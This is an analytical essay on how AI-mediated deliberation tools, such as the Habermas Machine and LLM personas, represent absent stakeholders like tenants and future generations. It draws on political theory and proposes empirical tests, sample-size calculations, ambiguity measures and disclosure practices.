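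The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through punishment from an older kind, in which representatives explain their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge argues that explanation can be enough when people choose a representative who already shares their aims, because they then have less need to monitor and punish. Her argument partly supports digital representatives, if users can establish at the start that the agent shares their aims. Evidence from the home-energy agents suggests this is harder than it seems, since people approved of agents that later contradicted them.

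### Surrogates and members of the group

People sometimes get help from a representative they had no part in choosing. When a legislator represents people outside their own district, Mansbridge calls this surrogate representation. For example, Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts, saw himself as representing gay and lesbian people across the United States, most of whom could not vote for or against him.

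Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, accepts that surrogates, who speak for people who did not choose them, fail the usual tests of accountability. She proposes judging the system as a whole instead of each representative's relationship with the people represented. In a drafting session, a homeowner whose daughter rents might raise the danger of eviction. On Mansbridge's approach, it matters less that no tenant chose this homeowner than whether the entered views together cover tenants' main concerns. A persona could help fill a gap in that coverage. But human surrogates sometimes feel responsible to the people they speak for, and the organisers would have to take on that responsibility for a persona.

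For some groups, having a sympathetic outsider speak is not enough. In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Anne Phillips argued that politics had paid too much attention to which ideas legislatures represent and too little to who is there to put them forward. People who have been excluded need to be present partly because equal standing is valuable in itself, and partly because nobody can list all of a group's concerns in advance. Members have to be there to respond when a new proposal comes up or a compromise starts to leave them out.

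Mansbridge reaches a more conditional version of this conclusion in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). Disadvantaged groups gain from being represented by their own members in at least four situations: when they distrust the dominant group, when their interests on an issue have not yet taken clear form, when society has treated them as unfit to rule, and when they have little reason to regard the institution as legitimate.

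An AI stand-in fails most of these tests however accurate it is. A perfect simulation of a tenant does not show that tenants are fit to take part in government, and tenants who distrust the council have little reason to trust a model prompted by the council. The stand-in's accuracy is also doubtful when people's interests are not yet clear, because a model trained on past text has less to draw on. For example, tenants may still be working out what they think of a new kind of tenancy contract that appeared last month.

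Including a tenant in the group also creates problems. Tenants disagree with one another, and a single tenant in a group of five may be atypical of tenants. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into a group's informal representative by treating their words as the group's, even if the person doesn't want this or know about it. If the other four participants, or the generator, treat one tenant's remarks as the position of tenants in general, that tenant becomes an informal representative without being asked and without other tenants' approval.

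### Claims that people can reject

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) describes representation as claims that people make and others accept, dispute or ignore, rather than as a fact that an election or a sample establishes. A claim has five parts: a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object related to a real referent, and offers the claim to an audience.

Suppose organisers send a council a statement that "residents support the proposal, provided that traffic is kept away from the school". The organisers are the makers, and the statement is the subject. The object is a picture of the residents as people with one view and one condition. The actual residents, including those who never replied, are the referent. The council is the audience.

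Saward separates the object (the group as portrayed) from the referent (the actual people) because makers of claims always select and shape what they portray. He argues that Pitkin treated the represented as already known, so that a representative only needed to pass on information about them. A language model that condenses a hundred opinions into one paragraph also creates a portrait of the group, even if every sentence has some basis in what people wrote.

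Saward holds that people can always "read back" a claim by challenging how it portrays them. Absent stakeholders can do this only if the statement reaches them. If the council files it without publishing it, tenants' silence doesn't mean they accept it. Publishing a draft and allowing time for replies comes closer to what Saward describes, particularly if the organisers send it to the people who did not respond the first time.

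Using an AI stand-in adds another claim, that its words show what tenants think. This claim is addressed to the other participants or the drafting software, and tenants usually see neither the claim nor the persona. Saward warns that people who claim to represent others can silence them by speaking in their place and making their absence seem acceptable. But a claim can also give people something to organise against. Tenants who discovered that a council had consulted a simulated tenant might well demand a real consultation.

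Saward's account is mainly a way to analyse representation, not a test of its legitimacy. People can accept a claim because they are badly informed, or reject a fair one, so the number of objections does not settle how well a statement represents absent stakeholders. A chance to object is still important to them.

### Representing discourses instead of persons

In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose a way to represent people without including them all. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about what matters and who can act. Debates on crime, for example, include one discourse that treats crime as a rational choice and favours deterrence, and another that stresses social causes and favours social policy. Few issues have more than a handful of relevant discourses, so a small forum can include all of them even when it leaves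 out almost everybody affected.

Dryzek and Niemeyer want proposals to face criticism from every relevant direction. They would not allocate seats by the number of people who hold each view, because a large majority may only reinforce its own opinion. They suggest that a forum could even benefit from a viewpoint that nobody holds, like that of the devil's advocate who used to argue against candidates for sainthood.

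They suggest using Q methodology to find the discourses. Researchers collect statements people have made about an issue and choose 35 to 60 of them. Each participant sorts these from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then identifies a few typical sorting patterns and calculates how closely each participant matches each one.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. One still supported democracy despite its failures, and its closest match was a public relations manager, who scored 70 out of 100. Another favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. Its closest matches, both scoring 60, were a student and a construction worker, and the construction worker claimed not to care about politics. An organiser who filled seats by age and occupation would have had no reason to pick these people.

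Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that this method has a problem with authorisation, because social scientists choose the representatives. They suggest asking the people who match a discourse closely to select its representative, and inviting outsiders to comment on the choice. Representatives may change their minds, but to be accountable they have to explain the change in terms that make sense to others who share the discourse.

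Drafted statements could easily fail that last test. If tenants fear that landlords will evict them and the generator writes that "the proposal may have implications for housing stability", the statement includes their concern in a form they might not recognise. Dryzek and Niemeyer give a similar example of environmentalists who stop speaking of nature's intrinsic value and speak instead of its economic benefits.

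An AI stand-in might qualify as a representative of a discourse, because Dryzek and Niemeyer leave open whether particular persons have to do the representing. But they want researchers to use statements from ordinary political language instead of making up their own, so a persona written from the single word "tenant" would be a poor candidate, and a model given interviews with tenants would be a better one.

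The disagreement with Phillips has practical consequences. If a persona raises the fear of eviction and the final statement fully addresses it, the discourse is represented even though no tenant was present. If tenants attend but are too afraid of their landlords to mention eviction, the group is present but its most important argument is missing. An organiser who follows Phillips would recruit more tenants and try to make it safe for them to speak, while one who follows Dryzek and Niemeyer would look for missing arguments.

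Which approach is better depends partly on the wording of the statement. A list of considerations for a council to weigh needs the arguments, and who supplied them matters less. But a claim that tenants accept the proposal needs evidence from tenants themselves, however well their arguments are represented. Wording also affects whether numbers matter. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite Mansbridge for the view that deliberation doesn't require speakers in proportion to the citizens who share their perspective, but a claim about what "most residents" think depends on how many of them think it.

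### Proxies for people who can never object

Unborn people cannot authorise a representative, punish one or reject a claim in time to change it. A proxy is the best they can have, while tenants could have something better. Arrhenius treats the representation of unborn people as a separate boundary problem, and Saward notes that Andrew Dobson, Robert Goodin and Robyn Eckersley have tried to extend representation to future generations or nature.

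In 1996, Dobson proposed a substitute electorate, in which people committed to environmental sustainability would elect some members of parliament to act for future generations. These members would have some authorisation and accountability, but only through living environmentalists, who may be wrong about what future generations will want. It seems safe to assume that future people will want a habitable climate, but much less clear whether they would rather inherit nuclear waste or higher emissions.

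Climate policy also influences who will be born, since it changes where people live and whom they meet. There is therefore no fixed set of future people whose votes a predictor could estimate. This resembles Goodin's puzzle, in which who is affected depends on the decision.

Only one of Pitkin's three elements of representation, acting in people's interests, remains for people who were not heard, and others have to judge whether a proxy does so. A discourse can also have a representative before the people who will benefit from it exist. Dryzek and Niemeyer imagine tribunes who would speak for sustainable development within national governments, but expect the governments that most need such tribunes to be the least willing to admit them.

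A group statement on climate policy could meet this standard by setting out the long-term costs and naming who raised them. It should not say that future generations agree. An AI stand-in for future people has no special access to their wishes, because it has no data from them. It may identify costs that participants overlook, but so can a human proxy, whom living people can question and replace if the reasoning is poor.

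Foreigners affected by a decision are in a different position because they are alive and can say whether whoever speaks for them is representing them accurately. Organisers therefore have much less reason to rely on guesses about them. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss Dennis Thompson's proposal for a "tribune for non-citizens", who would speak for people outside the borders of the state making the decision.

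### Democratic objections to the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine embodies a very narrow idea of deliberative democracy. Participants never answer one another's arguments, so if they change their minds, they are responding to a text that an algorithm predicts they will accept rather than to reasons from their peers.

In an ordinary meeting, a surrogate, such as a homeowner who worries about evictions, can try to win over the other participants. This is harder in the Habermas Machine, where the others learn of the concern only if the generator includes it in a draft.

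Palomo Hernández also objects that the process leaves out parties, associations and other organisations that connect a small forum with the wider public. Absent people often depend on these organisations. Members of a tenants' union, for example, can elect and remove its leaders, so the union meets Pitkin's formal conditions better than any participant or persona could. The experiments collected opinions only from individuals. Organisers could invite the union to submit a view, but they would have to decide how to count one text written for thousands of members.

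The choice of questions has also been criticized. In the experiments, a language model generated questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. People outside the research team could not add questions, so a group could be missing from the agenda as well as from the input. Palomo Hernández accepts that the system does not require researchers to set the questions, since participants could choose their own topics.

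The most fundamental objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that the researchers misread Habermas. On this account, Habermas described consensus as unattainable and meant only that people should argue with a willingness to reach agreement. Both the result and the procedure must remain open to challenge, which is particularly valuable to absent stakeholders because their first chance to object may come after the group has finished.

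Parts of the critique are too strong. The charge that the system maximises total satisfaction fits the 2022 forerunner better than the later version, which counts rankings. Palomo Hernández also argues that the process cannot end without agreement, but Tessler and colleagues say that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The main experiments mostly sought shared positions, though, so using the system to state disagreement remains largely untested. Palomo Hernández worked from published descriptions because the system was not open to the public.

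AI can also make a human-run process look inclusive. At a European Citizens' Panel on learning mobility in 2023, organisers used an image generator to produce portraits of the people the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who one observer noted were mostly missing from the panel itself.

The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues contains a reply to these critics, though it does not address them by name: human-run consultation also excludes people. Focus groups are small, and citizens' assemblies take so much time that people with more resources tend to dominate. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on allocating donated kidneys in the United States that produced a widely praised result but took 20 years. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, has argued that equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve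 together. AI mediation might ease that conflict by admitting many more people at low cost, and Tessler and colleagues say that this would narrow the gap between participants and the people affected by the outcome.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who compares the Habermas Machine with an ideal assembly, since real assemblies leave out almost everyone. It is less convincing as a claim about what the system has achieved, because the groups in the experiments had at most five members. The largest amount of text a model can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, but nobody has shown that a statement written from thousands of opinions would serve each contributor well.

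Tessler and colleagues suggest building up to large groups in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters.

Combining statements in levels could include a small group and still leave out its argument. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 residents fear eviction and are spread randomly across the tables. Only about three tables would have two or more of them. If the system dropped every objection raised by just one participant, table or cluster, the fear of eviction would almost certainly disappear before the final statement, although all 30 had entered their views. Residents could at least trace where it was lost if they could inspect the statements at each level, as Tessler and colleagues propose. Organisers could also seat people with a shared concern together,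 if they knew about the concern beforehand.

Consulting more people helps most when people are absent because consultation is expensive. It does nothing for 16-year-olds while the rules admit only adults, and little for people who stay away because they distrust AI or the institution that uses it.

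## Tests that show how a statement serves people outside its input

Organisers need to know how well a statement suits people they did not hear from. The usual measure of success, approval, doesn't show this because researchers mostly collect it from the people whose views they entered. Tessler and colleagues report that statements revised after critiques won more approval, but that approval came from the participants who had written the critiques. Bakker and colleagues report that in about 41% of the rounds where a group started out divided, a statement won unanimous support, meaning that all the group's members, never more than five, at least somewhat agreed with it.

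Even if organisers survey the whole population, publishing only the average rating can hide disagreement among people whose views were never entered. Suppose 90% of people rate a text 5.5 out of 7, and the absent 10% rate it 2, which means "disagree". The mean is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.15, still above "somewhat agree". The mean could be the same if everybody mildly liked the text.

The lowest average in any group, here 2, reveals the loss. So does Polis's score, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates. If 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority agree with a statement, overall agreement is 82%, but the score is only 0.09. When Huang and colleagues applied this score to public proposals for a language model's constitution, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. But both measures require someone to first identify the absent group and obtain ratings from its members. Five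 kinds of test can help with that.

### Leaving out opinions at random

The simplest test is to repeat the experiment in which Bakker and colleagues found an inclusion gap of 0.47 points. Organisers would choose at random whose opinions to leave out.

A better version would add a second statement, drafted from all the opinions, and have everyone rate both. Comparing each person's two ratings would show what excluded members lost by being left out and what the others gained. Participants would believe the system had used their opinions, so organisers should explain the omission afterwards.

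Some large data sets would allow a version of this test without new participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 300 opinions on each of ten questions and had models summarise samples of between 10 and 300 of them. It then used a trained scoring model to judge how well each summary represented the opinions in its own sample. If it had also scored each summary against the opinions left out of its sample, such as the other 290 for a summary of ten, it would have estimated the inclusion gap for each model at different sample sizes. This would be quick, since the scoring model takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, but the scores would only predict what the contributors themselves would think.

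Leaving out people's input at random shows whether a generator uses what people write, but it doesn't reliably show what happens when a whole group is missing.

### Leaving out a whole group

To learn what happens when no tenant takes part, organisers have to recruit tenants and withhold all their opinions from one of two drafts. The software writes one statement from everyone's opinions and another from everyone's except the tenants', and the tenants rate both without knowing which is which. No test of this kind with an AI drafting system appears to have been published, but health researchers have run close equivalents in which people did the drafting.

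Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, randomly assigned six Quebec communities to two ways of choosing priorities for improving chronic disease care. Health professionals and patients chose together in three communities, while professionals chose alone in the other three. Everyone worked from the same list of 37 quality indicators, and patients in all six communities had already voted on what mattered most to them. Timely appointments came second in that vote, yet none of the professionals who worked alone made them a priority.

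The correlation between patients' and professionals' priorities rose from 0.27 to 0.69 where patients took part, but only from 0.18 to 0.19 where they did not. Some of the larger rise came from patients lowering the priority they gave to respect and empathy, which few professionals had supported.

Professionals in both sets of communities rated their chosen indicators as equally credible, important and feasible, and were about equally willing to use them. Their ratings therefore did not show that one of the patients' main concerns was missing. The trial had only six communities, but it is the clearest available demonstration that the people present can approve a result just as strongly when they have left somebody out.

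A smaller study, *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2018), found a subtler difference. The researchers set up two panels of eight to draft questions for a guideline on brain scans in diagnosing dementia. They assigned the physicians at random and gave one panel four lay members, including a person with mild cognitive impairment. The panels produced largely similar questions, but only the one with lay members proposed examining whether impairment had developed by particular times and how fast it progressed. The four physicians on that panel did 81% of the talking. With only one panel of each kind, the difference may have been due to chance.

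Software makes such comparisons easier because it can draft from the same opinions with and without one group's contributions. But a model's wording varies between runs, so organisers need several drafts of each kind to distinguish the effect of the omission from ordinary variation. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a similar check on single clauses, in which the software rewrites a clause without the contributions it seems to come from. Zaghouani estimates that this would take about two hours of processing for 5,000 participants, but has not yet tried it.

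Organisers can run a test that leaves out a group's views only if they have thought of that group and managed to recruit it. Tenants who agree to take part may also differ from those who never answer the council's letters.

### Asking people who took no part

Another option is to show the finished statement to a fresh sample, as Fish and colleagues did with their slate on abortion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes a much larger exercise, in which 4,500 US participants judged summaries of other people's opinions. Each participant wrote an opinion first, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was. Writing first is a sensible precaution, because a fluent summary might otherwise influence the opinion they compare it with.

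The results need to be broken down by group, and the choice of groups can change the findings. A separate part of the same research defined a minority in two ways, as people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' and as people whose answers were unusual in content. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. One person who was unsure about tariffs felt part of a minority but had given a quite common answer. Another made the rare argument that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but did not feel part of a minority.

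The scoring model rated summaries as less representative of both kinds of minority. On tariffs, the gap for people who considered themselves a minority was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale. These people's opinions were used in the summaries, so the gap does not describe absent stakeholders. It is also a prediction, and the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. Organisers should not yet replace human raters with either model.

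Small groups need extra recruitment because a sample of 1,000 people contains only about 20 members of a 2% group. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the group's average has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A low average may mean that the statement overlooked tenants' concerns, or that it reflects a compromise tenants would have disliked even if they had taken part.

### Redrafting with the missing views

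Organisers can separate those causes by collecting opinions from members of the absent group and having the software redraft the statement with these opinions added. The newcomers should write their opinions before they see the first draft, so that it doesn't limit what they raise. Organisers then compare the two drafts for new claims, conditions and reasons, and ask both the newcomers and the original participants to rate them. Because any added opinions may change the text, the software should also produce a control draft with the same number of extra opinions from people like the original participants.

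Ratings from this test also have to be reported by group. Suppose tenants are 10% of the population, and the redraft raises their average rating from 3 to 5 while lowering everyone else's from 5.5 to 5.3. The overall mean rises from 5.25 to 5.27. An organiser who looked only at the mean would conclude that the tenants' opinions had made no difference.

This test also seems to have no published example with an AI drafter. The nearest parallel is OMERACT, a network that holds conferences to agree on what rheumatology trials should measure. It began in 1992 and has actively involved patients since 2002 (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007, *OMERACT*). Once patients were involved, the network added fatigue to its core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* reports that clinical trials now widely measure fatigue.

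Comparing the old and new lists shows which concern was missing, which ratings of the old list might never have revealed. But the account relies partly on its authors' own experience of the network, and there was no comparison group, so researchers might eventually have added fatigue without patients' involvement. The test also doesn't work for people whom organisers cannot reach at all.

### Checking stand-ins against real people

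Organisers who have used personas or digital representatives can compare them with real members of the group. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes two checks, using gender as the example. The first is whether the answers fit common sense. Simulated men and women should not disagree about whether a circle is round, but they might well disagree about abortion. The second compares the simulated answers with a small survey of real people on the same topic. Both checks can show when a model's answers contain a false division between groups or omit a real one.

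The common-sense check takes almost no effort, but a model could easily pass it and still be wrong about what tenants think of a rent policy. A survey of 50 randomly chosen tenants would estimate their support to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect errors as large as those Jang and colleagues found in Korean personas, which averaged 29 points, but it would miss smaller ones.

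The comparison also has to treat silence the same way for people and AI stand-ins. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* reports full consensus in 24% of human groups under its default scoring, but in 57% when only members who had posted a message were counted. In the 45 groups where every member had posted, which are a fairer match for simulated groups, the rate was 51%. Using the 24% figure would therefore exaggerate how much more readily AI agents agree than people do.

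A more direct check would be to draft one statement from the stand-ins' views and another from real members' views, then ask the real members to rate both. But organisers who can find 50 tenants for a check could enter those tenants' opinions instead. Checking makes more sense for a stand-in they plan to use repeatedly, though one that does well on rents might still do badly on evictions.

### How many people a study needs

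For a comparison between two separate sets of people, the usual formula for the number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the study should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a gap of 0.47 points and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives about 160 people per arm. With a standard deviation of 2, it gives about 285.

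Members of a drafting group rate the same text, so their ratings tend to be alike and each adds less information than an independent rating would. A study that assigns whole groups to one arm or the other therefore needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many raters, where m is the number of raters per group and ρ is the correlation between their ratings. The last column below assumes groups of five and a correlation of 0.1.

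| Gap to detect | People per arm, independent ratings | People per arm, in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 565 | 791 |
| 0.47 points | 160 | 224 |
| 1 point | 36 | 50 |

A study of how a statement serves tenants needs this many tenants, not just this many participants. Two arms of 160 require 320 tenants. If a tenth of the people who answered an advertisement were tenants, organisers would have to screen about 3,200 people. Zaghouani recommends 150 participants per condition, partly to allow analysis of subgroups. A subgroup that made up a tenth of them would have 15 members per condition, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 1.5 points.

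The test would need far fewer tenants if each one rated both versions of a statement. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 80 tenants in total would be enough to detect a gap of 0.47. However, people who see both versions side by side may exaggerate the difference. And if all 80 rate the same two texts, the result applies only to those texts. To evaluate the drafting system, organisers would have to test it on many questions.

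### How a vague statement can pass

A statement that "rents should be fair to everyone" might do well on every one of these tests, even though it would give a tenant facing eviction no protection. Tenants and landlords could both rate it 6, whether or not their opinions were in the input. A fresh sample would probably approve of it too, a redraft might not raise anyone's rating, and personas would easily predict the result.

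Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Between April and July 2024, they used AI in dialogues with more than 100 peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own online dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. Software filled in the missing votes and picked out statements with support across the groups, and GPT-4 models condensed these into short collective statements. Reviewers from the different sides checked the wording before all participants voted on the result.

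At least 84% of each group agreed with each of the ten statements published from the joint dialogue. But Konya and colleagues warn that people on opposing sides agree more readily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones. A method that searches only for agreement may therefore favour text too general to be useful, for example as the basis of a peace agreement.

Their own results are mixed on this point. The lowest agreement, 84%, was for a demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. But a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages was also concrete, and at least 92% of each group supported it. Participants' rankings separated the statements much better than approval did. For each of the five demands to world leaders, agreement in the least supportive group was between 90% and 94%, but on a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the ceasefire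 demand got 0.88 and the others got between 0.27 and 0.33. Asking people to rank statements is thus an easy way to find out which ones they care about, though it won't help if all the statements are vague.

The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so their agreement does not show what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept. Konya and colleagues suggest holding the final vote with representative samples, by telephone and in person, including people in rural areas and refugee camps. That would be a fresh-sample test designed to reach people an online process misses.

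### Measuring specificity alongside approval

One way to catch vague statements is to score their quality separately from their support. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, in which a language model rates how concrete and testable a statement's positions are, from 0 to 100. The scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

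Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, instead measure whether people agree on what a text would mean in practice. Raters consider a series of concrete cases and answer two questions about each: does the text permit this, and does it prohibit this? An answer that it only permits the case counts as 1, an answer that it only prohibits it counts as 0, and anything else counts as 0.5. If x is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is

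d = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The text's ambiguity score is the average of d over all the cases. Suppose a landlord raises a rent by 8% after insulating the building. If half the raters think "rents should be fair" permits this and half think it prohibits it, x is 0.5 and d is 1, the maximum. If nine in ten think it permits the rise, d is 0.36. If the text instead said that rents may rise by no more than 3% a year, nearly all the raters would agree that it prohibits the rise, and d would be close to 0.

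A text that doesn't address a case also scores 1 on it, because raters will answer that it neither permits nor prohibits the case. This could make the measure particularly useful for absent stakeholders. If organisers asked tenants to supply some of the cases and the tenants described an eviction, a statement that didn't address evictions would score 1 on that case. The same statement might appear perfectly clear if only landlords supplied cases.

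Dong and colleagues also used language models to simulate the raters. On 20 policies about speech at universities, the simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with scores from human raters. Directly asking a model how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. On policies the researchers wrote to mislead a model asked this way, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. Guides like the one in *Agora* may have the same weakness when a model applies them.

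The measure also produced evidence that vagueness does not win wider support. In four Polis discussions from Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous comments did not reliably attract more agreement across opposing groups. Among statements from the Habermas Machine, more ambiguous ones drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed changed little. These results are only suggestive because they rest on simulated raters and do not control for length. If they hold, vague statements are not especially popular but provoke few objections, so they will tend to pass tests that look for dissent or for gaps between groups.

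Organisers should therefore report approval and ambiguity together for each version of a statement. A redraft that gets slightly less approval but settles what happens to tenants facing eviction may serve them better than the original. Some ambiguity is deliberate, as when people agree on a goal and leave the details for later. The statement should then make clear which details remain open.

### What a published statement should disclose

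Readers need some of this information alongside the statement. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that people should be able to trace an AI summary of public input back to the evidence, and that those it represents should be able to contest it. For a group statement, this means organisers should disclose at least whom they asked, who answered, which claims are based on predictions, and how people who were left out can object.

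In a town where 300 of 1,000 residents replied to a consultation, a suitable note might read: "We wrote to all 1,000 residents, and 225 of the 400 homeowners and 75 of the 600 tenants replied. The people counted as supporting the traffic condition include 40 who did not mention it but who a model predicted would agree. Any resident may object by 30 June, whether or not they replied, and we will publish our answers." This note would stop a council from reading "residents support the proposal" as the view of the whole town.

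Predicted votes can be used at different stages, and a reader needs to know which figures they affect. In the peacebuilders' project, software predicted missing votes to decide which ideas went forward, but the published percentages came from a final vote in which participants judged every statement themselves. The same percentages would be much weaker evidence if they were based on predicted votes.

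Full disclosure can also put people at risk. Zaghouani notes that linking each clause to the contributions behind it may discourage people from speaking candidly, and tenants who fear their landlords would have good reason to worry. Konya and colleagues withheld separate results for each side so that nobody could use them to stir up division. Instead, they published the lowest level of agreement in any group, without identifying the group.

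Zaghouani also proposes an objection procedure in which a participant could flag a clause, explain the problem in up to 100 words and normally get a response within four hours. In an invented example, 12 of 200 participants want better transport for disabled people, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that this leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the system offers new wording. But the procedure is open only to participants who believe a clause misrepresents their own contribution. If no disabled person had taken part, nobody would have had standing to object.

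Absent stakeholders are covered only if the right to object belongs to anyone the statement represents or affects. They also need more than four hours, since they may not know that the consultation took place. Organisers should send the draft to people who did not reply, notify groups such as tenants' unions, let people object without giving their names publicly, and leave time to redraft before the council acts on the text.
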